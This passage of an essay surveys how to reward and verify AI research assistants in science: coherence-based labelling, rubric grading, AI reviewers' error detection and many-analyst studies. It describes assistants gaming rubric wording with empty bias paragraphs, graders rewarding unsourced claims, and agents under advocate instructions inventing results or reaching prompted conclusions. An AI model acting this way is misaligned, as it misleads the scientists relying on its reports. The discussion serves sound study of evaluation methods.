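Their main reply is to use a large and varied pool. They prove that honesty is still approximately the best policy when participants start with different beliefs, if there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs are representative of the same population. The proof doesn't cover participants who collude. It also addresses differences in belief, whereas the 90 assistants share a mistake, perhaps because they all learned from the same papers about tree rings. Adding more assistants trained on those papers wouldn't help.

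### Labels that fit together

Another kind of reward signal depends on whether a model's answers to many questions make sense as a set. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization, which labels claims as true or false without any human labels. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × P − I

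P, the mutual predictability, is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each label when predicting it from all the others. I is the number of contradictions, and α, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between P and I.

Suppose the claims include "the village emptied around 2100 BC", "the village emptied around 1900 BC" and "the latest potsherds date from about 2100 BC". Labelling the first and third claims true raises P, because each makes the other easier to guess. Labelling the first and second claims true adds to I, because they contradict each other. Without I, the model could often get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

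There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways to relabel the claims involved and choose the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U has gone up. If U has gone down, keep it with probability exp(−drop ÷ T).
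5. Repeat from step 2 with a slightly lower T.

T starts at 10, so at first the method has an 82% chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 2. After 2,500 steps, T is about 1.1 and the chance is about 17%. Accepting some bad changes early on keeps the search from getting stuck. The method can also return to a claim and correct its label. Developers then train the model on the finished labels.

The table compares the accuracy of models trained on these labels with that of models trained on labels from people or an answer key.

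| Task | Coherence labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of these blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the method brought out an ability the model couldn't have learned from their labels. Wen and colleagues thought the results were too good to be true, so they reran the experiment on a file with the answers removed, and one of them replicated it with separate code. They also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

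*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this works. A model fitted closely to a few labelled examples can learn their quirks. Preferring answers that are jointly likely under a model already trained on a large body of text keeps the fitted model's answers close to what that text makes plausible. On this account, coherence supplements some supervision elsewhere in training, even though the coherence step uses none.

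### A false story can be coherent

The method can only find concepts that the model already has. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked for the better poem in each pair. The method did no better than guessing. That failure is easy to spot, but a failure is harder to notice when the labels follow a familiar concept other than the truth.

For example, an assistant might conclude that the canal silted up, the fields dried out, the people moved upstream, and new villages appeared there. Each claim makes the others more likely. But raiders could also have wrecked the canal, and that story would be just as coherent. If archaeologists have written more about silt than about raiders, a language model will probably predict the silt story more easily. The coherence score would then partly measure how often people have told a story.

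In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind, including a stand-in for internal coherence maximization that takes less compute. Their tests covered three kinds of difficulty that earlier tests had mostly left out.

The first was a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced it by less than 5 points. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

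They also found that methods trained on computer commands that were all or nearly all safe were poor at recognising malicious ones. Archaeologists might have a similar problem if nearly all their reports were correct, since the method would have few examples of wrong ones.

Finally, the researchers mixed maths problems with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. A good method would have reported high confidence on the maths and low confidence on the politics, but these methods reported about the same confidence on both. An assistant trained this way might therefore express as much confidence about why the villagers left as about when their pottery was made.

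Canavan and colleagues found these failures because they had the answers to their test questions. They warn that a method could fail without anyone noticing on questions without known answers. Some of their mixtures were artificial, and they didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, so the results don't show that internal coherence maximization would fail the same way.

### Marking against a rubric

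A rubric is a list of criteria for good work. Experts write it, and a model then grades thousands of reports against it. Rewarding rubric scores seems more transparent than rewarding coherence, because anyone can read the criteria and argue about them.

*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example of a benchmark from climate science. Six senior academics chose about 30 questions on each of six topics from the logs of a public climate chatbot. A larger group, mostly PhD students and postdocs with some volunteers from a climate education group, wrote answers with AI help, then compared the answers in pairs and recorded 8,654 preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the answers and preferences into a draft rubric for each question, and the senior academics revised it.

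Each rubric has a grading scale and a "cheat sheet" of essential points and common mistakes. The answer with the most votes to a question about one set of climate simulations named the wrong version of the atmospheric model, and the rubric listed this as a mistake to look for. So a rubric can be better than the votes that went into it, at least on facts that somebody can look up.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, comparing two at a time. It judged each pair three times in each order, because models can favour whichever answer comes first. A program checked whether the links in the answers worked. The results became Elo scores, which work like chess ratings.

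| Source of the answers | Model grader | PhD students and postdocs | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| People with AI help | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

The grader and the larger group disagreed most about GPT-5, which the grader ranked first and the group ranked last. When the senior scientists judged 72 of the disputed comparisons, their ranking was close to the grader's. Huebscher and colleagues think the larger group had become used to Gemini's style while preparing the benchmark.

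This is some evidence that a model's grades can be closer to a senior scientist's than a junior scientist's are. But the senior scientists' scores have margins of more than 100 points either way. These scientists had also edited the rubrics the grader used, so its grades probably reflect some of their priorities.

The researchers then removed parts of the grader's instructions. Removing the rubrics for individual questions barely changed the order of the top models. Removing the instructions to penalise bad links raised o3's score from 1019 to 1321, even though about a quarter of its links were invented. Much of the grader's value therefore came from checking links, which a simple program can do.

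ClimAgent, Wang and colleagues' climate-science system, has a simpler grading scheme. GPT-4o reads each report and gives marks out of ten for how well it analyses the problem, justifies its assumptions and methods, produces something practical and scientific, and discusses its results and biases. Five PhD students also scored 100 of the solutions by the same standards. The overall averages were 8.94 and 8.89, which Wang and colleagues take as support for the model's grading.

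Average scores can match even when the graders disagree about every report. If the students give two reports 10 and 8 and the model gives them 8 and 10, both sets of scores average 9. A reward signal has to score the better report higher, and matching averages don't show whether the model's scores do.

### A paragraph about rainfall

The main weakness of a rubric is that an assistant can satisfy its wording without doing what the rubric's writers intended. Suppose experts write a short rubric for reconstructing past temperatures from tree rings. One assistant removes the trees on dry ground before it starts and mentions this in half a sentence. Another keeps them and writes a thoughtful paragraph about why rainfall is unlikely to matter.

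| Criterion | Available | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| States its assumptions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives a margin of error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests the formula on withheld readings | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discusses whether the trees followed rainfall | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The second report wins even though its curve is wrong. After enough training, every report would contain such a paragraph, so readers would learn nothing from its presence. ClimAgent's grading encourages the same behaviour because it gives marks for identifying and correcting biases. A grader who sees only the report can tell that it discusses a correction but not whether the correction worked.

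The climate benchmark already shows a hint of this. When the grader had rubrics for individual questions, it often gave high marks to claims that matched the rubric but had no source. It was stricter about ignoring unsupported claims when it didn't have those rubrics. The grader seems to have relied on the rubric's description of a good answer and paid less attention to where the answer came from.

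One of ClimAgent's case studies shows how a sensible-sounding answer can hide missing work. Asked how Typhoon Doksuri affected China's weather in 2023, the agent tried to search the literature but failed because software was missing. It relied instead on what typhoons usually do, and answered that the impacts "likely included heavy rainfall, flooding, and disruptions to daily life". This is almost certainly true, but the same sentence would fit most typhoons that reach land. The agent did add that a detailed analysis would need more data.

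Supporters of rubrics can reply that experts should keep revising them. Huebscher and colleagues found that their rubrics helped mainly with the kinds of answers used to write them, and they want future rubrics to adapt as models change. A criterion could also require evidence instead of discussion, such as the curve with and without the dry trees. That would catch the second report, but only if someone had thought of rainfall when writing the rubric.

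### Mixing in some known answers

The most general reply is that developers don't have to rely on these scores alone. They can mix in questions with known answers and give those questions extra weight. Suppose an assistant gains g points by pleasing the grader on a question nobody can check, and loses L points when the same habit makes it wrong on a question with a known answer. If a share p of the questions have known answers, the habit stops paying when

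p × L > (1 − p) × g

If one question in ten has a known answer, L has to be more than nine times g. This only works if the assistant can't tell which questions have known answers and the habit leads to wrong answers on those questions. With an invented past, the habit would lead to wrong answers if the researchers had included trees whose growth follows rainfall. But the assistant might be able to tell that the past was invented, because simulated data can look different from real data.

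Canavan and colleagues tried a version of this by combining a coherence method with training on easy questions whose answers they had. They also combined the votes of many simple methods, hoping at least some would correlate with the truth. Both ideas helped sometimes, but not reliably. However, their easy questions were very easy, such as whether one number is larger than another. Questions closer to the real task might work better.

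Developers can also use known answers to choose the scoring method itself. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several models as the expert on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. Developers could similarly use the Nazca candidates to test whether peer prediction, coherence or a rubric best separates the real figures from the false ones. The result would justify some trust in the best method for spotting figures in photographs, but much less for explaining why people drew them.

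## Can a reviewer recognise a wrong conclusion?

Expert approval, debate verdicts and rubric scores all depend on a person or a model reading the work and deciding whether to believe it. People who want scientists to draw the conclusions themselves tend to think a good reviewer can usually recognise a wrong one, while those who would rather wait for later evidence or test assistants on known answers mostly doubt it. The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different errors in mind.

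A report on the meadow bird could be wrong because the assistant invented a county survey or counted blanks as zeros. The method could also be poor, for example if the assistant never asked which of the sprayed meadows farmers had drained. Or the conclusion could be false even though the data and method were sound. For example, foxes might have raided more of the sprayed meadows in years when nobody was recording foxes. Nothing in that report would look wrong, and a reviewer could object only if they knew about the foxes from another source.

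### Invented references and broken code

Fabrication is the easiest of these to catch, but reviewers still miss a lot of it. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a publication that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A program that looks up every reference would catch most of the fabricated ones.

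Coding errors are harder to recognise because the finished text may show no sign of them. Nobody seems to have tested this in archaeology, ecology or paleoclimate, but *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) did so with medical data. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes treated at a London hospital, for which a published analysis and its code already existed. They ran the agent 27 times, with different amounts of guidance and freedom. In nine of the runs, it had to write and carry out its own plan. In two of the agent's three modes, all six of these runs lost the same 184 cases because the code excluded a boundary value it should have included.

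Good plans did not reliably lead to good code. The two best plans led to the worst results. One of them explicitly excluded a variable from the formula, but the agent's code included it. In another run, which followed the researchers' plan, the agent got an effect backwards and reported that patients with better sight at the start "paradoxically" kept good sight for less time. An eye doctor might have found that suspicious, but would have had to read the code to find the cause.

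Even the published analysis wrongly treated two eyes of the same patient as unrelated, and the agents made the same mistake. A reviewer who compared the agents' results with the published ones would have taken the shared mistake for confirmation.

Reading only the finished paper also seems to be a weak check on AI-written research more generally. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers produced by nine agents, and that only three of the agents produced any paper that passed. Study contracts address this weakness by giving the reviewer something to compare the paper with.

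### Finding errors that somebody already knows about

The usual way to test reviewers is to give them papers with known errors and count how many errors they find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* did this with 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best language model of early 2025 found about 21% of the errors.

Models have improved a lot since. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, classified the errors that can occur in economic studies of policies such as taxes and subsidies, and measured what share of them AI reviewers detect. The first reasoning models found around 30%. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models found five in six, and in July one of the best, Codex 5.6 Sol, found 99%. The economic studies are a fair comparison for the meadow bird case, because they also try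 to work out from observational data whether one thing caused another.

The 99% applies to papers with a single error. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper had several, which is a problem because careless analyses usually contain more than one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding when a person could safely skip the review.

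Every test of this kind is also limited because somebody has to recognise an error before adding it to the list. The lists therefore contain invented data, broken code and faulty methods, but not errors caused by a factor that nobody recorded. A model could find 99% of the listed errors and still miss every false conclusion that competent people reach from good data. These tests are now good evidence that AI can do much of the checking of code and methods, but they don't show whether anybody can catch those false conclusions.

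### What a flag is worth

The share of errors a reviewer catches is only half of what one needs to know. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones and also objects to 20% of the sound ones. The reviewer then raises

0.70 × 100 + 0.20 × 900 = 70 + 180 = 250 flags

of which only 70, or 28%, are right. The other 750 claims pass, including 30 wrong ones. If b is the share of claims that are wrong, c the share of wrong claims the reviewer catches and f the share of sound claims the reviewer wrongly flags, then

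share of flags that are right = bc ÷ (bc + (1 − b)f)

The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Claims that are wrong | Wrong claims caught | Sound claims flagged | Flags per 1,000 claims | Flags that are right | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 250 | 28% | 30 |
| 10% | 99% | 20% | 279 | 35% | 1 |
| 10% | 70% | 2% | 88 | 80% | 30 |
| 2% | 70% | 20% | 210 | 7% | 6 |

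Cutting false alarms makes the flags much more reliable, whereas catching nearly every error barely helps, as the second row shows. So an ecologist can't tell from a headline figure of 99% whether a flag is worth spending an afternoon to check.

The reviewer in the first row is still useful, because only 4% of the claims that pass are wrong, down from 10% before review. But unless somebody checks the 250 flagged claims, 180 sound ones get thrown away with the 70 wrong ones. When the verdicts also serve as a reward signal, training will discourage whatever those 180 have in common, which might be wide margins of error or surprising results.

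A checker's flags are more likely to be correct in fields where errors are common. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a GPT-5-based checker that looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged 4.7 per paper, and people confirmed about 83% of a sample of its findings. That impressive rate was easier to reach because nearly every paper had a few mistakes.

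The 70% catch rate in the example also doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose 40 of the 100 wrong claims come from fabrication or bad code, 40 from poor methods, and 20 are false conclusions reached by sound methods. If the reviewer catches 38, 30 and 2 of these, the total is still 70. Of the 30 that remain, 18 are false conclusions from sound methods, so their share of the errors has risen from a fifth to three fifths. Better tools for checking code would raise that share further. Checking code is still worthwhile, but a reviewer's overall catch rate is a poor guide to the errors that survive review.

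### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer published the results of an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked astrophysics papers for errors. Handmer said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and found nearly 1,000 major errors in highly cited work, most of them still uncorrected. The published list had 872 entries.

Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, argued in his reply, *In defense of astrophysics* (2026), that many of these were the AI's errors. He pointed out that the check of the 50,000 papers screened for things like plagiarism, retractions and chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 entries came from a closer reading of only 659 papers, including the 200 most cited.

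Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, then looked at a few entries about papers he knew. Heavier galaxies tend to contain more heavy elements, and the first entry concerned a 2015 paper that claimed its simulations matched how this relation has changed over time. According to the audit, the match depended on mixing calibrations, which are the formulas that convert a galaxy's light into an estimate of its heavy elements. Torrey thought that "match" was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported it, so it was not an error. The audit's corrected version relied on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid using alone. Torrey had also co-written one of the papers critical of the original claim, so he had little reason to defend it out of loyalty.

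This is a good example of a false alarm, but it can't show how many of the 872 entries are false alarms. Torrey checked only a handful, and he picked papers he was familiar with. Even if three entries drawn at random were all false alarms, the share of false alarms on the whole list could plausibly be as low as 37%, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. Handmer could be wrong on every point in Durrett's post and still have found hundreds of real mistakes. Some entries are also less a matter of opinion than the first. The fourth, for example, is the claim that a method for simulating exploding stars fails to conserve momentum exactly, which a reviewer should be able to settle with algebra. Asking specialists to judge 100 entries drawn at random would give the share of real errors to within about 10 percentage points, which would be much more useful than further argument about the top of the list.

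Mathematicians have had a better experience. Castillo-Ramirez's *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real, including one in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had published and long been unsure about. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that a larger search for counterexamples found major errors in about 6% of 656 preprints from before August 2026, but in only two of 137 from August and September. Many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain some of the drop.

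A mathematician can quickly check whether a counterexample works, and so can quickly dismiss a false alarm. Archaeologists and paleoclimatologists would face something closer to the dispute about calibrations. Settling it requires someone who knows which calibrations the field trusts and why, and the audit was supposed to save that person's scarce time.

A reviewer grading answers can also mark one wrong by mistake. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists rechecked model answers that standard tests had counted as wrong. In most of the cases they examined, the fault lay with the grader, the reference answer or the question. Corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one test from 47% to 79%.

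### Good marks and unusual answers

The largest experiment on this question in any of the three sciences comes from ecology. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams, with 246 analysts in total, and set one question for each of two unpublished datasets. The first was how the number of siblings in a nest affects the growth of blue tit chicks. The second was how grass cover affects the number of *Eucalyptus* seedlings. The teams chose their own methods and produced 141 usable estimates for the blue tits and 85 for the seedlings.

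The average blue tit estimate was clearly negative, so chicks with more siblings grew less. But individual estimates ranged almost continuously from a large negative effect to none, and a few were statistically significant in the opposite direction. The average seedling estimate was only slightly negative and could easily have been zero. Most seedling estimates lay between weakly negative and weakly positive, though a few were far from the rest. About a third of the seedling estimates were statistically significant in one direction or the other.

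An editor who received just one of these analyses wouldn't know how different the others were, and would probably rely on peer review. So Gould and colleagues also collected reviewers' ratings of the methods. The ratings varied a lot, but they weren't strongly related to how far a result lay from the average. The choice of variables didn't predict unusual results well either.

The experiment leaves open whether reviewers can recognise a wrong answer, because nobody knows the right answer and the average may itself be wrong. Suppose most teams overlooked something about the seedlings and a few careful ones allowed for it. The careful teams would be far from the average, and a perceptive reviewer would give them high marks. The same reviewer would give low marks to analyses that were far from the average because they were bad. The two effects could cancel out, leaving no overall relationship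 between marks and distance from the average, even though the reviewer was right every time.

Noisy ratings could also hide a real relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between analyses rather than differences between reviewers. With a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only 0.2. More reviewers per analysis would help with this.

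Still, the blue tit result should worry people who rely on peer review. It makes biological sense that chicks with more siblings get less food, and most analyses supported this. The teams that found a significant effect in the opposite direction therefore probably got at least the direction wrong, and the reviewers' ratings apparently did little to single out results like theirs. Reviewers in the experiment by Miao and colleagues passed most of the slanted analyses. They had much the same problem, because they could judge only whether a method was defensible.

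### Choosing between proposals

Some reviewers have to judge research before it has any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models share experienced researchers' judgement about which AI safety proposals are better. Good work is hard to recognise in that field too. Researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model passes on a pair if it prefers the proposal the researchers preferred.

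The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. The other leading models scored lower, down to about 41%, which is no better than chance. So a model that finds nearly every known error in an economics paper may still be little help in choosing between two research plans.

With 92 pairs, though, a score of 60% has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, so the range includes the 50% expected from guessing. A reader of the LessWrong forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By that reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

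The human figure of 77% also needs care, because it describes experts judging proposals about which they had strong views. Before the discussions, and before Baig and colleagues dropped the judgements that researchers felt unsure about, the labels matched other researchers' opinions only 53% of the time. Afterwards they matched 68% of the time. On an ordinary pair, two experts might agree hardly more often than they would by chance. All of these figures measure agreement with people's preferences, because nobody knows which of the proposals would have worked.

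### What the reviewer has to bring

When reviewers do catch a false conclusion in a report that looks sound, they usually rely on knowledge from outside the report. The scientists in the Atlantic assessment knew of ocean measurements that the assistant had left out. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation and more than 110 drafts, and found that judging whether the work was accurate required expertise in the subject.

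Recognising a wrong conclusion takes the right expertise, which a journal may not have. *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes a paper based on an idea from GPT-5 that passed review at *Physics Letters B*. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim read the paper after publication and eventually decided it was nonsense.

A much longer dispute concerns the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that began about 12,900 years ago, around the time the Clovis culture ended. Some researchers believe a comet broke up over the Earth and caused it. Their evidence comes from archaeological sites and sediments, but the argument also depends on how shock waves affect minerals and the ground. *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that 85 papers on the hypothesis have drawn comments on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published work. Mark Boslough, a physicist and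 long-standing critic, says the authors understand shock waves very differently from the physicists who study them. One author, Moore, replies that the problems are procedural rather than scientific, and would have preferred to correct the papers.

There may have been a comet despite the retractions, because a poorly argued paper can have a true conclusion. The case shows how a claim can pass reviewers who know about sediments and then fail with a reader who knows about shock waves. An AI reviewer could be valuable because it has read about both. It would at least make it easy to ask which other specialists should see a paper.

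A reviewer who uses outside knowledge to reject whatever conflicts with accepted views will catch many false conclusions, but will also reject true ones that overturn those views. Archaeologists who believed that Clovis people came first had good reason to doubt that people had lived at Monte Verde earlier. For twenty years they would have marked that conclusion as an error, and a model trained on their verdicts would have learned to do the same.

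### Putting a known answer into the experiment

Ecologists could settle much of this by repeating the experiment by Gould and colleagues with data for which the true answer is known. A small group would simulate thirty years of meadow bird counts in which an insecticide cuts numbers by exactly 20%. The simulation would also include drained fields, volunteers of uneven skill, and foxes, but the data files would omit the foxes. Then 150 teams, some human and some AI, would each estimate the insecticide's effect and write a report.

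Ecologists, AI models and ecologists working with an AI critic would review the reports. Each reviewer would state the probability that the estimate was within five percentage points of the truth. The organisers could compare these probabilities with the real errors, which Gould and colleagues had no way of doing. They could also check whether the ratings followed the truth or merely the average of the 150 estimates. With 150 reports, a correlation has a standard error of about

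1 ÷ √(150 − 3) = 0.08

so even a modest relationship of 0.25 would stand out clearly.

The organisers would also record whether the error in each wrong report came from the code, the method or something missing from the data. If reviewers flag 20% of the sound reports and also 20% of those that are wrong because of the foxes, their flags don't help identify errors of that sort. If they flag 60% of the latter instead, their flags do help, and approval would be a better reward signal than its critics expect. The reviewers shouldn't know how many reports are wrong, because people who expect half of them to be wrong will read more suspiciously than they do at work.

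Paleoclimatologists could do the same with an invented past in which the growth of some trees follows rainfall. But their simulations, like the simulated meadows, would contain only problems that the organisers had thought of. Archaeologists can avoid this because they have excavated many sites whose results remain unpublished for years. Assistants could write reports on these sites from the survey maps and surface finds alone, reviewers could judge the reports, and the excavators could then share their notebooks. The notebooks would settle when people lived in a village and perhaps whether its canal silted up, but they may not explain why the people left.

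## What does agreement among analysts show?

When reviewers can't tell whether a conclusion is right, scientists can still give other analysts the same question and compare their answers. Multiverse analysis, the m-value and peer prediction all depend on such comparisons. But analysts can agree because each of them interpreted the evidence correctly or because they all made the same mistake, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

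### Fifteen histories of the same summers

In a many-analyst study, independent teams answer the same question from the same data. Paleoclimatologists published one in 2021. Fifteen experienced groups received the same nine sets of tree-ring widths, from cold places such as the Alps, northern Scandinavia and Siberia. Each group had to reconstruct Northern Hemisphere summer temperatures over the last 2,000 years as reliably as it could. The experiment was double-blind to keep the groups' choices independent.

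The groups differed at nearly every step. Nine groups used all nine datasets, five used seven, and one used five. They adjusted differently for a tree's age, which affects the width of its rings. Most reconstructed the average temperature for June to August, but some chose longer or shorter seasons. No two groups fitted the rings to the same thermometer data.

The average of the 15 reconstructions followed measured temperatures well, with a correlation of 0.79 from 1794 to 2016. Every group also found cooling after the largest volcanic eruptions, but they disagreed about how much. Eight groups ranked the summer of 536 as the coldest of all, and estimates for that summer ranged from 0.38 °C to 3.36 °C below the 1961–1990 average.

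Part of that gap comes from how the organisers aligned the curves. They matched them over 1961–1990, which made the curves agree in that period but allowed them to diverge further back. When the organisers instead matched them over the cold years 536–565, the spread shrank in the sixth century and grew in the twentieth. The three-degree gap therefore partly reflects disagreement about how much colder 536 was than today, not only about the temperature in 536 itself.

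The organisers considered the average of the 15 reconstructions the most robust estimate, though they thought it probably understated how much temperatures varied. They also said nobody can rank the reconstructions objectively, because the true temperatures are unknown. The average can still be more robust if the groups' errors differ, because curves that are too cold and too warm partly cancel out, even when nobody knows which is which. But if 14 groups had shared a poor method and one had found a better one, the average would be worse than the best curve, and nobody could tell from the curves alone.

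The experiment contains a likely example of an error that averaging can't remove. A tree often grows slowly for a while after a bad year, so narrow rings make a cold spell look longer than it was. The density of the wood that forms late in the season is less affected by this lag. A separate reconstruction from wood density shows much warmer summers by the second year after an eruption, when the average from ring widths still shows cold ones. All 15 groups worked from ring widths, so their agreement is poor evidence that summers took that long to recover.

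### A hundred claims, five analysts each

Researchers in other fields agree about as imperfectly. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers reanalyse the original data for each claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the published conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite effect. Only about a third of the estimates were close to the published effect size.

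All of the reanalysts upheld the claim in 34 of the 100 studies. If every claim had been equally fragile, with a 74% chance that any one reanalysis would support it, five reanalyses would all agree about

0.74⁵ = 22%

of the time. The real figure is higher, so some claims are sturdier than others, and a handful of reanalyses can help to find them. The reanalysts had the original papers, however, and may have stayed close to their methods, in which case fully independent analysts would agree less.

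Fewer than a third of the claims from observational studies held up in every reanalysis, compared with nearly half of those from experiments. Ecologists and archaeologists often can't run experiments, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for their fields. Gould and colleagues also found that analysts' results varied widely in ecology.

### Thousands of AI analysts

Nobody seems to have repeated the tree-ring experiment with AI research assistants. The evidence on how much they agree comes from social science, finance and a trial with programmers.

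Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents built on four language models test three hypotheses, each on its own dataset. One was that soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players, and another was that AI help makes programmers slower. The researchers specified exactly which quantity to estimate and left everything else to the agents. Another AI system then read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results or unsuitable methods. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. Their results still differed, and on the third dataset, about television news and political views, they differed even in the direction of the effect.

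The instructions made a large difference. Each agent had one of five personas, ranging from a sceptic who suspected the hypothesis was false to an advocate told to find the strongest possible support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on the question about programmers. The advocate's instructions were crude, though, and included the words "I DONT CARE HOW". The auditor rejected 57% of the advocate runs, compared with 23% of the runs with neutral instructions, and excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

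Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same question about immigration and welfare in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. An anti-immigration persona changed their agents' methods but not their estimates or conclusions. Miao and colleagues found a stronger effect when their agents played scientists with strong beliefs, perhaps because they repeatedly reminded the agents of their personas.

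Alizadeh and colleagues tested two agents, and an open instruction to look for supportive findings changed the conclusions of one of them. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same. The prompt produced the agreement among those runs, which would have looked impressive to anyone who counted conclusions. An ecologist who tells 100 assistants that she is looking for evidence against an insecticide may get the same kind of agreement.

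### One choice, opposite answers

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked six questions about how the market had changed. Much of the disagreement came from a few choices. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found it had risen by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it had fallen by 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the answers about volume. The two groups were answering different questions, and both answers can be right because the share price rose.

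The agents also shared habits that someone who read only their reports would not notice. All 150 fitted a trend over time, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier finance experiment had used a method based on relative changes. Gao and Xiao admit that the wording of their instructions may have encouraged this. But on the question of market efficiency, every agent that ran on the Opus model chose one measure and 87% of those on the Sonnet model chose the other, which the wording can't explain. Someone who had used only Opus might have mistaken the agents' identical choices for a consensus among analysts.

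Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, compared AI agents with the 164 human teams from that earlier experiment, using the same data. They reduced each analysis to a standard list of choices and recalculated its result from the list. The agents' recalculated results were less spread out than the human teams' on all six questions, and centred on a different value on the more complicated ones. The middle half of the agents' originally reported estimates spanned a narrower range than the human teams' on three questions, an equal range on one and a wider range on two. So the agents seem to make more uniform choices than people do, but something in how they carry them out adds variation that the list doesn't capture.

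Some of that uniformity was an improvement. Many of the human teams worked with relative changes, which lower the estimate when researchers compound them from daily data, and the agents avoided that combination. Agents are also not always more uniform than human teams. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex used about as many different methods as human teams did, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many models.

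Gao and Xiao then tried to reduce the spread in their agents' results. Written reviews from other AI agents left it almost unchanged, even though 42% of the agents changed a measure. Next, every agent saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99%. But on trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports' arguments had convinced them, most should have moved in the same direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were largely imitating. Developers who rewarded assistants for agreeing, and let them read one another's drafts, would probably be rewarding a lot of imitation.

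### What a hundred runs are worth

The value of a group depends on its correlated errors, which are errors that several analysts or models tend to make together. Suppose n analysts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If V is the variance of one analyst's error, the error of their average has a variance of

V × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

When r is zero this is V ÷ n, the usual gain from averaging. Otherwise the group does only as well as a smaller group of fully independent analysts, whose size is

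effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 runs with r = 0.3, that is

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 ÷ 30.7 ≈ 3.3

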